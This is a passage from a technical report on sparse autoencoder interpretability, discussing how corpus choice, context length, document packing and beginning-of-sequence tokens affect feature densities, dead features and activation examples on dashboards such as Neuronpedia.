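Bricken and colleagues saw a second, ultra-rare group of features in their small model. *Open Source Replication and Commentary*, an early forum post that repeated their experiment, also found this group but no completely dead features. The post reports that the ultra-rare features were all essentially the same feature. A larger corpus would supply more examples for features like these but might not reveal separate meanings.

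But a rare feature can also be easy to interpret. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE for a model that interprets medical scans. In a random sample of 500,000 data points, one feature fired on only 159 (0.03%). Its label, about a raised half of the diaphragm, scored 0.97 out of 1 in a detection test. The study found no correlation between density and interpretability.

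Other researchers use different cut-offs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a feature as dead once it has gone 5 million of the model's internal vectors without firing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts both features that never fire and those whose activations stay near zero, typically below 0.0001. On Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, one evaluation uses a "dead latent threshold" of 15 and a total of 2 million tokens. If this means that a feature must fire at least 15 times, one that fires on 1 token in 200,000 would fail about 92% of the time, although it would fire about 50 times in 10 million tokens. A percentage of dead features therefore means little without the cut-off, the number of tokens and the corpus.

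Synthetic data can remove the doubt about the corpus. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known concepts, and even the rarest has a base firing rate of 5 in 10,000. Every concept will therefore appear many times in a large evaluation set, so a feature that never fires is much more likely to result from a training failure than from missing data. Real text can't guarantee this coverage, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model or knows how often each one occurs.

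### Features that no input can fire

Some features are dead because of the geometry of the activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares SAEs trained with identical settings on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no features were dead for the language model GPT-2, while 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

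They explain the difference by splitting a feature's value before the ReLU step into two parts. Let $w_i$ be the feature's encoder weights and $\mu$ the average activation vector. At the start of training, when the offsets are zero,

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Part of a feature's pre-activation can be the same for every input, with only the rest depending on the content. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large entry contributes −10 on every input. The other entries will rarely, if ever, add enough to bring the total above zero, so the feature doesn't fire. With a weight of +0.01, the feature fires on every input. A large, constant entry can therefore create both dead and extremely dense features, regardless of the corpus.

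Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each entry. For a sample of $N$ inputs, they derive the share of features that the ReLU step silences before training begins:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The number of inputs affects the prediction only through $C$, which grows slowly, from 4.26 for 100,000 inputs to 5.20 for 10 million. At $\gamma = 3$, this hundredfold increase in inputs reduces the predicted share of dead features from 7.8% to 4.2%. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it reduces the share only from 39% to 36%, so more text helps little when geometry is the cause.

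The formula assumes that the varying part follows a bell curve, but real activations sometimes have more extreme values, which activate some features that the formula predicts will be dead. Even so, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with death rates across 454 combinations of models and layers. Subtracting the average activation vector from every input before training removed almost all of these deaths. For AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. The 98% includes features that were dead because their values were not among the $k$ largest.

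Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features for every language model they tested, so this kind of feature death is avoidable in language models. Some published SAEs may still contain features that died for this or other reasons.

For an individual feature, a researcher can sometimes prove from the weights alone that no input will work. With the encoder from the start of this report, a feature's value before ReLU can't exceed

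$$\|w_i\|\,\|x\| + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is its offset. If the weights have length 2, the longest activation vector the model produces has length 10 and the offset is −25, the maximum is −5, so the feature can never fire. If the offset were −15, the maximum would be 5, but the feature would reach it only if the model produced a long vector in exactly the right direction. Whether any text would do that is still an open question, and neither the weights nor an empty scan can settle it. A single successful input can.

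### Firing features that a dashboard lists as dead

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) looked for inputs that would activate 1,850 sampled Gemma 2 2B SAE features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's scans. In some of the model's SAEs, up to 29% of features had never fired in those scans. They report that the scans covered 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 3.2 million tokens, so a feature that never fired in them could still fire on up to about 1 in a million tokens.

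With no activation examples to work from, the researchers used the features' effects on the model's output. Their first method, VocabProj, multiplies a feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token:

$$s = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $s$ and suppresses those with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, then records which tokens' scores change the most.

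The researchers turned these tokens into about 1,600 test prompts per feature. Google's Gemini wrote 150 of these as sentences that fitted the feature's description, and each of the others was a BOS token followed by a random combination of one to 32 of the listed tokens. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt made it fire.

The researchers revived 491 features (62%) from SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, but only 85 (9.1%) from SAEs on the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The total of 576 is 31% of the 1,850 features in the sample. These counts and percentages imply a total of only about 1,730 features, so the researchers may have left some out.

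One revived feature, in layer 23, promoted words about games and players. It fired on a short prompt about player choice and branching stories in games. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote about football video games, balance between players and an evening of bowling. The feature seems to have a clear meaning that the dashboard did not show.

Most of the revivals are weaker evidence that the corpus made a feature look dead. Of the 576 revived features, 423 (73%) fired on a BOS token followed by one other token, and only 70 (12%) fired on a sentence written by Gemini. Almost no document consists of a single token, and the vectors at the start of a sequence can be unusual in ways that have little to do with the text. A feature that fires only on such a prompt can be activated, but it may never fire on text that anyone would read. The 70 features that fired on sentences,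 about 4% of the sample, are more likely to be ones that Neuronpedia's corpus missed.

The researchers don't report a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so it isn't clear how often the output tokens led them to the right input and how often almost any short prompt would have worked.

The low rate for MLP features doesn't prove that the rest are dead either, because a feature's output can be a poor guide to its input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on features with known examples. Gemini wrote five sentences that should activate a feature according to its description and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For GPT-2 small, VocabProj descriptions passed for 24% of residual-stream features and only 6% of MLP features. The search for MLP features may have used the wrong words for the same reason.

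### Density in a mixture

In a mixed corpus, a feature's overall density can hide large differences between the sources. If source $d$ makes up a share $w_d$ of the corpus and the feature fires on a share $p_d$ of that source's tokens, adding up the firings from every source and dividing by the total number of tokens gives

$$p = \sum_d w_d\,p_d$$

Suppose a feature fires on 30% of code tokens and 0.1% of all others, and code makes up 5% of the corpus. Its density is

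$$0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.001 = 0.01595$$

or about 1.6%. By the 10% threshold, the feature isn't dense in the mixture, although it fires on almost a third of code tokens and 94% of its firings are in code. On a corpus of code alone it would be dense. In a mixture, it would reach 10% only if code made up about a third of the tokens.

Because the overall density is a weighted average, it always lies between the lowest and highest densities of the sources. A feature that is dense in every source will therefore be dense in any mixture of them, and a feature that is dense in a mixture must be dense in at least one source. But a low overall density says little about a small source. Since no source can contribute more than all of the firings,

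$$p_d \le \frac{p}{w_d}$$

A feature with an overall density of 1.6% could have a density of up to 32% in a source that makes up 5% of the corpus.

The same reasoning applies to features that look dead. Suppose a feature fires only in code, once per million tokens. A 10-million-token mixture with 5% code contains only 500,000 tokens of code, so the chance of seeing no firings is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. In 10 million tokens of pure code, it would be $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. If one type of text makes up a share $w_d$ of a corpus of $N$ tokens and a scan finds no firings, the 95% upper limit on the feature's firing rate in that text is about $3/(w_d N)$, not $3/N$. For code in this example, the limit is 6 in a million.

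### What dense features do

Topical features like the one for code are dense only in the right corpus. Sun and colleagues studied features that seem dense for reasons inside the model. Using the 10% threshold, they found six kinds in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B:

- *Position* features track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input.
- *Meaningful-word* features separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
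- *Context-binding* features follow the current topic or entity within a document.
- *Nullspace* features respond to parts of the activation vector that have little direct effect on the next token.
- *Alphabet* features promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- *PCA* features follow the direction in which the activations vary most.

The strongest evidence that dense features aren't just products of training is the layer 25 retraining experiment described in the first section. As a control, Sun and colleagues instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, and the new SAE still learned many dense ones. They got the same result with two sizes of SAE. The number of dense features also settled within about 100,000 training steps and didn't fall with further training.

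Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(w_i^{enc}, w_j^{enc}) \cdot \cos(w_i^{dec}, w_j^{dec})\right]$$

where $w^{enc}$ and $w^{dec}$ are a feature's encoder and decoder weights. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent both ends of a scale. If most tokens lie clearly towards one end or the other, one of the two features will fire on most tokens.

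Gao and colleagues had noticed similar pairs in GPT-2 small, but the less dense feature always seemed uninterpretable to them, and they suspected that it existed only to cancel the other's false activations. The retraining experiment suggests that the underlying directions are real, but it doesn't show that both features in every pair have a meaning.

Sun and colleagues also removed the directions of some nullspace features and measured the change in entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing some of these features changed entropy far more than removing features from a random sample of 50. The effect shrank when they froze the step that rescales the activation vector, so the model apparently uses these directions to adjust its confidence through that step. Removing other nullspace features had almost no effect.

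A pair of opposite context-binding features in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified one feature or the other as the model continued a text, and had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

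If such a feature takes its meaning from the document, an ordinary dashboard will make it look meaningless, because the examples come from many documents. A language model explaining one of these features gave specific answers, such as mentions of the rock band Greta Van Fleet, when the examples came from a single document, and vague ones, such as references to a specific action or event, when they came from different documents. The specific answers alone would be weak evidence that the feature's meaning depends on the document, since any passages from one document are likely to share a subject. The steering results are more convincing, though Sun and colleagues don't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

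The evidence for the other kinds is mostly indirect. Sun and colleagues identified position and meaningful-word features by correlation, and alphabet features by calculating which tokens the features' directions promote. They explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse ones.

### Which features should stay dense in other text

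Sun and colleagues took their density figures for Gemma Scope from Neuronpedia and those for their own OpenWebText-trained SAEs from C4, so the two sets differ in both the SAEs and the display text. They didn't compare the same features' densities on different corpora, so the predictions in the table are inferences from what each kind of feature does.

| Kind of feature | Likely behaviour in other ordinary text (inference) |
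|---|---|
| Sentence position | Stays dense wherever text has sentences |
| Paragraph position | Usually stays dense, but may change in text with few paragraph breaks |
| Position in the whole input | Depends on the length of the passages |
| Meaningful words | Stays dense in prose, but may change in code or tables of numbers |
| Context-binding | Stays dense in documents with several topics or entities |
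| Nullspace | Probably stays dense, but may change where the next token is unusually predictable |
| Alphabet | Changes with the language and script |
| PCA | Probably stays dense unless the text is very unlike the original corpus |

Alphabet features are the most likely to cross the 10% threshold. The dense examples that Sun and colleagues list for layer 25 fire on 11% to 16% of tokens, so a modest drop could take them below it. A feature that promotes tokens beginning with "R" should fire less often in Russian or Chinese text, where few tokens begin with a Latin letter. These features were dense only in the model's final layer, and the first letter of the next token matters only near the end of the computation.

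Gao and colleagues found a recurring feature in GPT-2 small that doesn't clearly belong to any of the six kinds. It fired on about 20% of tokens, and its strongest activations were on repetitive sequences such as lists of dates, chapter numbers and records of chess games. It would probably fire more often on server logs and less often on novels, but its density is hard to predict because a random sample of its activations looked unrelated to repetition. If most of its activations are weak and have another cause, the feature could stay dense in a corpus with no repetitive text.

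## How does context length change the examples?

A feature for repetition can fire only if the repeated text appeared earlier in the context. Longer sequences include more earlier text, but they can also introduce errors.

### Three lengths

People use "context length" for three different numbers:

- The *display context* is the number of tokens the model reads in one sequence when the researcher collects activation examples.
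- The *SAE training context* is the number it read in one sequence when it produced the activations for training the autoencoder.
- The *snippet* is the part of the sequence that a reader or an explaining model sees.

Neuronpedia lists the display context and the training context separately, and the two can differ. For one SAE on an attention layer of GPT-2 small, both are 128 tokens. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, but their dashboards use 128.

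The snippet can be much shorter than the sequence the studied model processed. Paulo and colleagues gave their explaining model 32 of the 256 tokens in each sequence, so an activation could depend on more than 200 tokens outside the snippet. Showing more of the sequence can reveal what caused the activation, but it can't show text that the studied model never processed.

### What short sequences leave out

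Suppose a feature fires on a word only if something relevant appeared $d$ tokens earlier. If the researcher cuts long documents into sequences of $L$ tokens at arbitrary points, the chance that both places fall in the same sequence is

$$P = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)$$

| Distance to the earlier mention | 128-token sequences | 1,024-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 84% | 98% |
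| 100 tokens | 22% | 90% |
| 300 tokens | 0% | 71% |
| 700 tokens | 0% | 32% |

Short sequences also separate a paragraph from its chapter heading, a line of code from the definitions of its variables, and a chat turn from the turns before it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trained SAEs on 1.58 million turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contained 266 million tokens, or about 168 per turn. A 128-token passage is too short to hold one average turn, and the 512-token passages on the Gemma Scope 2 dashboards hold about three. A feature that fires when a user repeats a refused request for the fifth time would probably have few good examples at either length.

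Many features don't need this much text. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens activated 76% of the features in a layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 small. A feature may fire on a lone token for reasons that have little to do with its role in ordinary text, so this doesn't prove that those features represent single tokens. But Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found mostly simple features for single tokens and word pairs in GPT-2 small's early attention layers. More complex features appeared in the middle layers, so short sequences probably do less harm to examples from early layers.

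### One feature at 128 and 1,024 tokens

Kissane and colleagues describe a feature that depends on earlier text. It fires on the second "black" in a text such as "blackboard: shared black", where the model predicts "board" will follow again. Continuing an earlier pattern like this is called induction. The feature fires when any word that came before "board" is repeated, and they found hundreds of similar features for other predicted words.

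In a 900-token article about a school renovation, the word "blackboard" might occupy tokens 40 and 41, and "black" might appear again at token 340. With a 1,024-token display context, both are in the same sequence, and the feature can fire at token 340. With 128-token sequences, token 340 becomes the 84th token of the third sequence. "Blackboard" is in the first sequence, so the model can't use it and the feature stays at zero.

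If a corpus has equal numbers of such repetitions at the four distances in the table above, the 128-token display keeps 27% of them, and 79% of those are only 20 tokens apart. Many would probably come from lists, such as a shop's catalogue of whiteboards and blackboards, so a reader might label the feature "office supplies". The 1,024-token display keeps 73%, and only 34% of those are 20 tokens apart. Its examples could include stories, manuals and news articles, which would rule out "office supplies" and make the link to "board" easier to find.

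The reader still needs to see the earlier mention. If the dashboard shows only 32 tokens around token 340, the marked word "black" might appear in a sentence about paint. Other snippets might mark "card", "dash" and "key" without showing "board". The feature would then look meaningless, even though the model had read enough text to activate it.

More text can also prevent the feature from firing. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places that matched the pattern but didn't activate the feature. Often a stronger repetition suggested a different next word. Long sequences contain more of these competing patterns, so the number of firings may rise less than the formula implies.

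### What short sequences overstate

Cutting text into shorter sequences creates more sequence starts. The first ten tokens make up 7.8% of a 128-token sequence but only 1% of a 1,024-token one. If a cut falls in the middle of a sentence, the model may have to process "of the river was" with nothing before it. A feature that responds to missing context will look eight times as common in the 128-token sequences. A feature that fires only on the first 20 positions would have a density of 16% at 128 tokens and 2% at 1,024, so it would count as dense only at the shorter length.

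Some researchers may keep only the first 128 tokens of each document instead of splitting the whole document into pieces. This avoids contexts that start mid-document, but the examples are then mostly titles, bylines and opening sentences. A feature for the closing lines of a letter would have examples only from very short letters.

The first tokens are also unusually easy for an SAE to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues measured the error at each position for Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using sequences of 1,024 tokens and leaving out special tokens. The error started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on which part of the layer the SAE reconstructed:

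| Activations | Reconstruction error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is nearly flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP output | Peaks around the tenth token, then falls slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text, while MLP layers do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. They found similar curves for other layers, SAE widths and models. The effect on the model's next-token predictions was too noisy to measure well, but it also seemed slightly smaller at the start.

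For attention features, the error is still rising over the first 100 positions, which hold 78% of the tokens in a 128-token display and 10% of those in a 1,024-token display. The low error at the start doesn't make those tokens better examples, because their activation vectors probably contain less information about earlier text, which leaves the SAE less to reconstruct.

### Packing documents together

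Few documents are exactly 128 or 1,024 tokens long. Researchers can give each document its own sequence, fill the unused space with padding tokens, and leave those tokens out of the results. They can also use *packing*, which joins documents end to end, usually with an end-of-sequence token between them, and cuts the result into equal lengths. Packing wastes less computation and creates fewer sequence beginnings, but it can put unrelated text in front of a passage.

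Suppose the minutes of a school board come just before a separate article about a new school. If the model can attend across the boundary, the "board" feature may fire on "school" in the article. The activation is genuine, because "school board" was in the model's context, but nobody reading the article alone could explain it. Researchers can prevent this by blocking attention between documents. Without that block, a model may learn to discount text before the separator, but this isn't guaranteed.

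False context becomes more common as the packed sequences get longer. If every document has $D$ tokens and the cuts fall at arbitrary points, the share of tokens with another document somewhere before them is

$$\frac{L}{2D} \quad (L \le D), \qquad 1 - \frac{D}{2L} \quad (L \ge D)$$

When 500-token documents are packed together, 13% of tokens in 128-token sequences come after text from another document, compared with 76% in 1,024-token sequences. However long the sequence is, a token has at most 499 earlier tokens from its own document, so packing can't supply long-range examples that the corpus lacks.

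The nearest evidence on how joining texts affects SAE features comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared natural documents from the Pile with sequences made by joining sentences from different documents, using Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to know how long a feature's signal lasts in the model after the feature fires. With $p_j^{(t)}$ as the component of the activation vector at token $t$ along feature $j$'s direction, and $\bar{p}_j$ as its average, they computed

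$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E\left[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \bar{p}_j}{E\left[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \bar{p}_j}$$

A value of 1 means the whole signal remains $\tau$ tokens later, and 0 means it has returned to its average. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents for both models and both kinds of SAE tested. Earlier feature activations from natural documents also helped to reconstruct later vectors, but those from the mixed text did not.

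Features therefore carry information about the whole document, and mixing documents disrupts that information. But the mixed text changed subject with every sentence, which is far more disruptive than ordinary packing. Luo and colleagues also measured the signal along a feature's direction, not whether the feature fired again, so we can't tell from their results how many false examples a packed dashboard would contain.

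### Why the error seems to grow with length

A longer context can make an SAE look much worse without making its features worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) evaluated a public layer-6 SAE for Pythia-160M on separate chunks of 128 and 512 tokens without an added BOS token, and on packed sequences of 2,049 tokens.

| Context length | Tokens included | Variance along the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU outside that direction |
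|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | All but the first position | 80% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | All but the first position | 55% | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Total FVU is five times as high at 2,049 tokens as at 128. Yet the error outside the dominant direction, the single direction in which the activations vary most, is 8% lower. To see why, let $w_1$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The total then splits into two parts:

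$$FVU_{total} = w_1\,FVU_{dominant} + (1 - w_1)\,FVU_{outside}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero. The second part is $0.124 \times 0.194 = 0.024$ at 128 tokens and $0.670 \times 0.178 = 0.119$ at 2,049 tokens. The total rises because a smaller share of the variance lies in the dominant direction.

That share falls because the variance along the dominant direction comes largely from a few tokens with massive activations, many of them in first position. First-position tokens make up one in 128 tokens in the short sequences and one in 2,049 in the long ones. If each sequence of length $L$ has one extreme token, 30 units away from the others, and the remaining variance is 1, the extreme tokens add a variance of about $900/L$. The dominant direction then has 87%, 64% and 31% of the total variance at the three lengths, close to the measured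 shares.

First positions account for only part of the effect. Without them, the dominant direction still explains 80% of the variance in 128-token sequences and 55% in 512-token sequences. Other tokens must also have massive activations, and they too seem to make up a smaller share of the text as sequences get longer.

Packing probably had little influence on these figures. The 100,000 tokens of packed text held about 49 sequences but only 22 separators, and the results barely changed when Delisle and Tan removed them. But this is one SAE for one small model, so the slight improvement outside the dominant direction may not hold elsewhere.

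Lieberum and colleagues found that the error rises with position, which can be consistent with this improvement if activations also vary more at later tokens. Their curves show the reconstruction error itself, whereas FVU divides that error by the variance of the activations.

### Features that track position

Some features respond to a token's position rather than its content. Gao and colleagues examined the densest features in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same three. Two of them depended on position. One fired on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the sequence. The other fired on about 35% and was strongest early in the sequence, excluding the first position.

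The third had an activation of about 14.7 on the first token. It also fired weakly on many later tokens, for a total density of about 30%, but the researchers found no meaning in these weak activations and suspected interference. The top examples would all show it firing on the first token, whereas a random sample would look unrelated to position.

A reader can easily miss features that respond to position, because a snippet usually doesn't show where it came from in the sequence. If a feature strengthens with position, its top examples would come from near token 128 in a 128-token display and near token 1,000 in a 1,024-token display. In both cases, the marked words may have nothing in common. Automatic labels can also be ambiguous. On Neuronpedia, one GPT-2 small feature is labeled "tokens indicating position or location within a context", which could refer to a token's place in the sequence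 or to words such as "above" and "here".

Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B to find position features without relying on examples. For each dense feature, they correlated the signal strength along its direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. They counted a feature as tracking one of these distances if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Features that tracked position within a sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, while features that tracked position in the whole input occurred throughout the model.

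Newlines mark paragraphs only roughly, and distance from the last newline tends to correlate with distance from the last full stop. When Sun and colleagues added newlines just for formatting, the paragraph features didn't respond to them. These features seem to respond to real breaks in the text, so splitting a document into lines shouldn't reset them, but splitting it into separate sequences resets any feature that tracks position from the start of the input.

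### Longer than the SAE's training context

For some models, a display context longer than the SAE training context produces false examples. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position to each token's own vector. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, studied an SAE trained on these sums in sequences of 128 tokens. Because the inputs are just tokens plus positions, they could test every combination. They scored each feature by its highest average activation at any position:

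$$p_i = \max_{pos}\; \text{mean}_{tok}\; f_i(tok, pos)$$

Only about 50 of the 24,576 features tracked position. Most of these covered a range of neighbouring positions, though the first few positions each had dedicated features.

Past token 128, the position vectors were absent from the SAE's training data. Features for early positions began to fire at late ones, and features for particular words became unreliable. One feature that should respond to arrows such as "->" fired on the fragment "leep" late in the sequence. The reconstruction was worse than a random vector of similar length. A long display context would have put "leep" among the arrow feature's activation examples.

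Other GPT-2 small SAEs with the same training context also break down on longer text. In tests on sequences of 1,024 tokens, their error and number of active features stayed reasonable up to token 128 and then rose sharply, especially in the early layers. In one late layer, both stayed reasonable until about token 200. Position vectors explain the failure at layer 0, but they make up a much smaller part of the activations in later layers, so the failure there may have another cause.

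Chughtai and Lau doubt that this matters much for newer models, which don't use learned vectors for absolute positions. SAEs for Pythia, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers, don't seem to have the same problem. However, an SAE trained on short sequences may lack features for patterns that appear only in long ones.

### Very long documents

Ordinary SAEs process one token at a time, so their features may capture a document's words better than its overall character, even when the model has read the whole document. Der and colleagues tried to capture the overall character by averaging the activation vectors across a chat turn and training an SAE on the averages. They compared this SAE with an ordinary one trained on the same chats.

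Der and colleagues also tried both SAEs on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, treating each document as a single turn. For a 30,023-token research paper on computer graphics, the ordinary SAE's 128 features with the highest total activation covered programming, deep learning and academic writing but not computer graphics. The turn-averaged SAE did identify computer graphics. They present only two documents of this length, so this is suggestive at best.

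In their larger test, which used 2,000 chat turns, a language model judged that the turn-averaged features gave a more complete description than the ordinary features, ranked by highest activation, in 80% of comparisons. But in another test, where the task was to pick which of ten turns a list of features described, the ordinary features led to the right answer 95% of the time and the turn-averaged ones 74%. Averaging preserves the general subject and style but loses many distinctive details.

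A turn-averaged feature has one activation for the whole turn, so each activation example has to include the whole turn, and there are no marked tokens to show which part of it mattered.

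## What should be done with the beginning-of-sequence token?

If a language model was trained with a BOS token, researchers should usually put one at the start of every sequence but exclude it from the examples and density calculations. In many models, the token's activation vector has a far larger norm than those of the tokens that follow. If researchers count it like an ordinary token, a feature's top examples can all be BOS tokens. Omitting BOS from the input avoids this, but in some models ordinary tokens then get the unusually large norms instead.

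### Why the first token is unusual

In an attention layer, each token draws information from itself and earlier tokens, with attention weights that add up to 1. An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention whatever its content. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on harmful fine-tuning, defines the sink token as the one that receives the most attention from the others. It is usually the first token but can be at any position.

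Sinks usually occur with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a token's vector. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), these values appear on the first token or on other tokens that carry little meaning, and stay about the same size through the middle layers.

In a model that reads from left to right, every later token can attend to the first one, but the first can attend only to itself, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. In simplified form, an attention head adds

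$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\,W x_s$$

to the vector of token $t$. Here $a_{t,s}$ is the share of its attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. For the first token the only share is $a_{1,1} = 1$, so $o_1 = W x_1$ in every passage. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to this fixed step, which turns the first token's vector towards a direction that an MLP layer then amplifies. In nearly all the models tested, this happened whatever the first token was. Full stops and newlines can go the same way when they attend almost entirely to themselves.

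*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the jump in size happens at one layer. After that layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input, and attention sinks appear. One theory, which *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions in a literature review, is that a sink lets attention heads do almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant.

Attention sinks and massive activations don't always change together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a change to a model's design that cut its largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left the first token with about 30% of the attention. An SAE takes activation vectors as input, so researchers looking for tokens that could distort a dashboard should measure the lengths of those vectors instead of relying on attention maps.

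### How one token fills a list

The invented feature 412, which responds to kitchen measures, had a highest activation of 7.1, on "teaspoon", after the researcher left BOS tokens out of the results. Suppose the feature's encoder weights have length 1, the BOS vector has length 3,000, and the cosine similarity between them is only 0.01. Their dot product is then 30, and adding the offset of −0.6 gives an activation of 29.4. The BOS vector barely points in the feature's direction, but it is long enough to give BOS a higher activation than any word.

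The text after a BOS token cannot affect that token's vector, so the activation is 29.4 in all four sentences. On a dashboard with 24,576 passages, all the BOS tokens would tie for the highest activation. The dashboard would display an arbitrary 20 of them, each followed by text unrelated to the feature.

Sampling from the whole activation range wouldn't fully solve this. If a researcher divided the range from 0 to 29.4 into ten equal buckets, every activation on a word would fall in the lowest three, and the next six would be empty.

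The density changes too. If a feature fires on the BOS token and each sequence has $L$ tokens including BOS, its density is

$$p_{all} = \frac{1}{L} + \frac{L-1}{L}\,p_{text}$$

where $p_{text}$ is its density on the other tokens. With 128-token sequences, BOS adds at most 0.78 percentage points. That hardly matters for a dense feature, but it can make a feature that fires on almost no text look fairly common.

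A Gemma Scope feature in layer 1 of Gemma 2 9B has an automatic label on Neuronpedia about occurrences of the BOS token. The feature's density is 0.857% on passages of 128 tokens. If it fires on every BOS token, BOS accounts for roughly nine in ten of its firings, and its density on the other tokens is only about 0.08%.

The other feature, in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, has nine explanations on Neuronpedia from different language models. Eight describe the beginning of a text or sentence, most of them naming the BOS token, and the ninth describes legal or structured standards. But the feature fires on 34.9% of tokens, so BOS can account for at most 2.2% of its firings. Even if the feature fired on all of the first ten tokens of every passage, those tokens would account for less than a quarter of its firings. The eight explanations may describe the strongest activations accurately, but they don't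 explain most of the feature's activity.

This problem probably affects only a minority of features. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that keep only the 64 largest activations on each token. The BOS vector never changes, so the same features, at most 64, fire on it every time. In their SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, 64 features are 0.4% of the dictionary. SAEs that use a threshold don't cap the number of features that can fire on a token.

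### Three separate choices

"Using BOS" can refer to three decisions: whether the model reads the token, whether the SAE is trained on its activation vector, and whether the token counts towards the examples and densities.

| Model reads BOS | SAE trained on its vector | BOS counted and shown | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Examples come from the kind of vectors the SAE was trained on |
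| Yes | No | Yes | The SAE processes an unfamiliar vector, which may top many lists |
| Yes | Yes | No | Examples are readable, but features that fire only on BOS look dead |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Some features correctly show nothing but BOS |
| No | Either | Not applicable | In many models, the first word gets the extreme vector |

Lieberum and colleagues followed the first row when they trained and evaluated Gemma Scope. The dashboards with BOS labels appear to follow the second row, since an explaining model could hardly have named the token without seeing it in the examples. The features with those labels probably activate on BOS because their directions happen to overlap with its very long vector. They can't have learned to detect BOS, because the SAEs were never trained on that vector.

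Given the third row, researchers should be careful about calling features "dead". Delisle and Tan found 62 features in their Llama SAE that fire almost only on BOS. Researchers who exclude BOS from their counts should record such features separately, so that nobody mistakes them for training failures.

### Why leaving BOS out of the input is different

To find out where the massive activations are, Delisle and Tan measured the dominant direction's share of the variance. With $\mu$ as the average vector and $v_1$ as the dominant direction, also called the first principal component, the share is

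$$w_1 = \frac{\sum (v_1 \cdot (x - \mu))^2}{\sum \|x - \mu\|^2}$$

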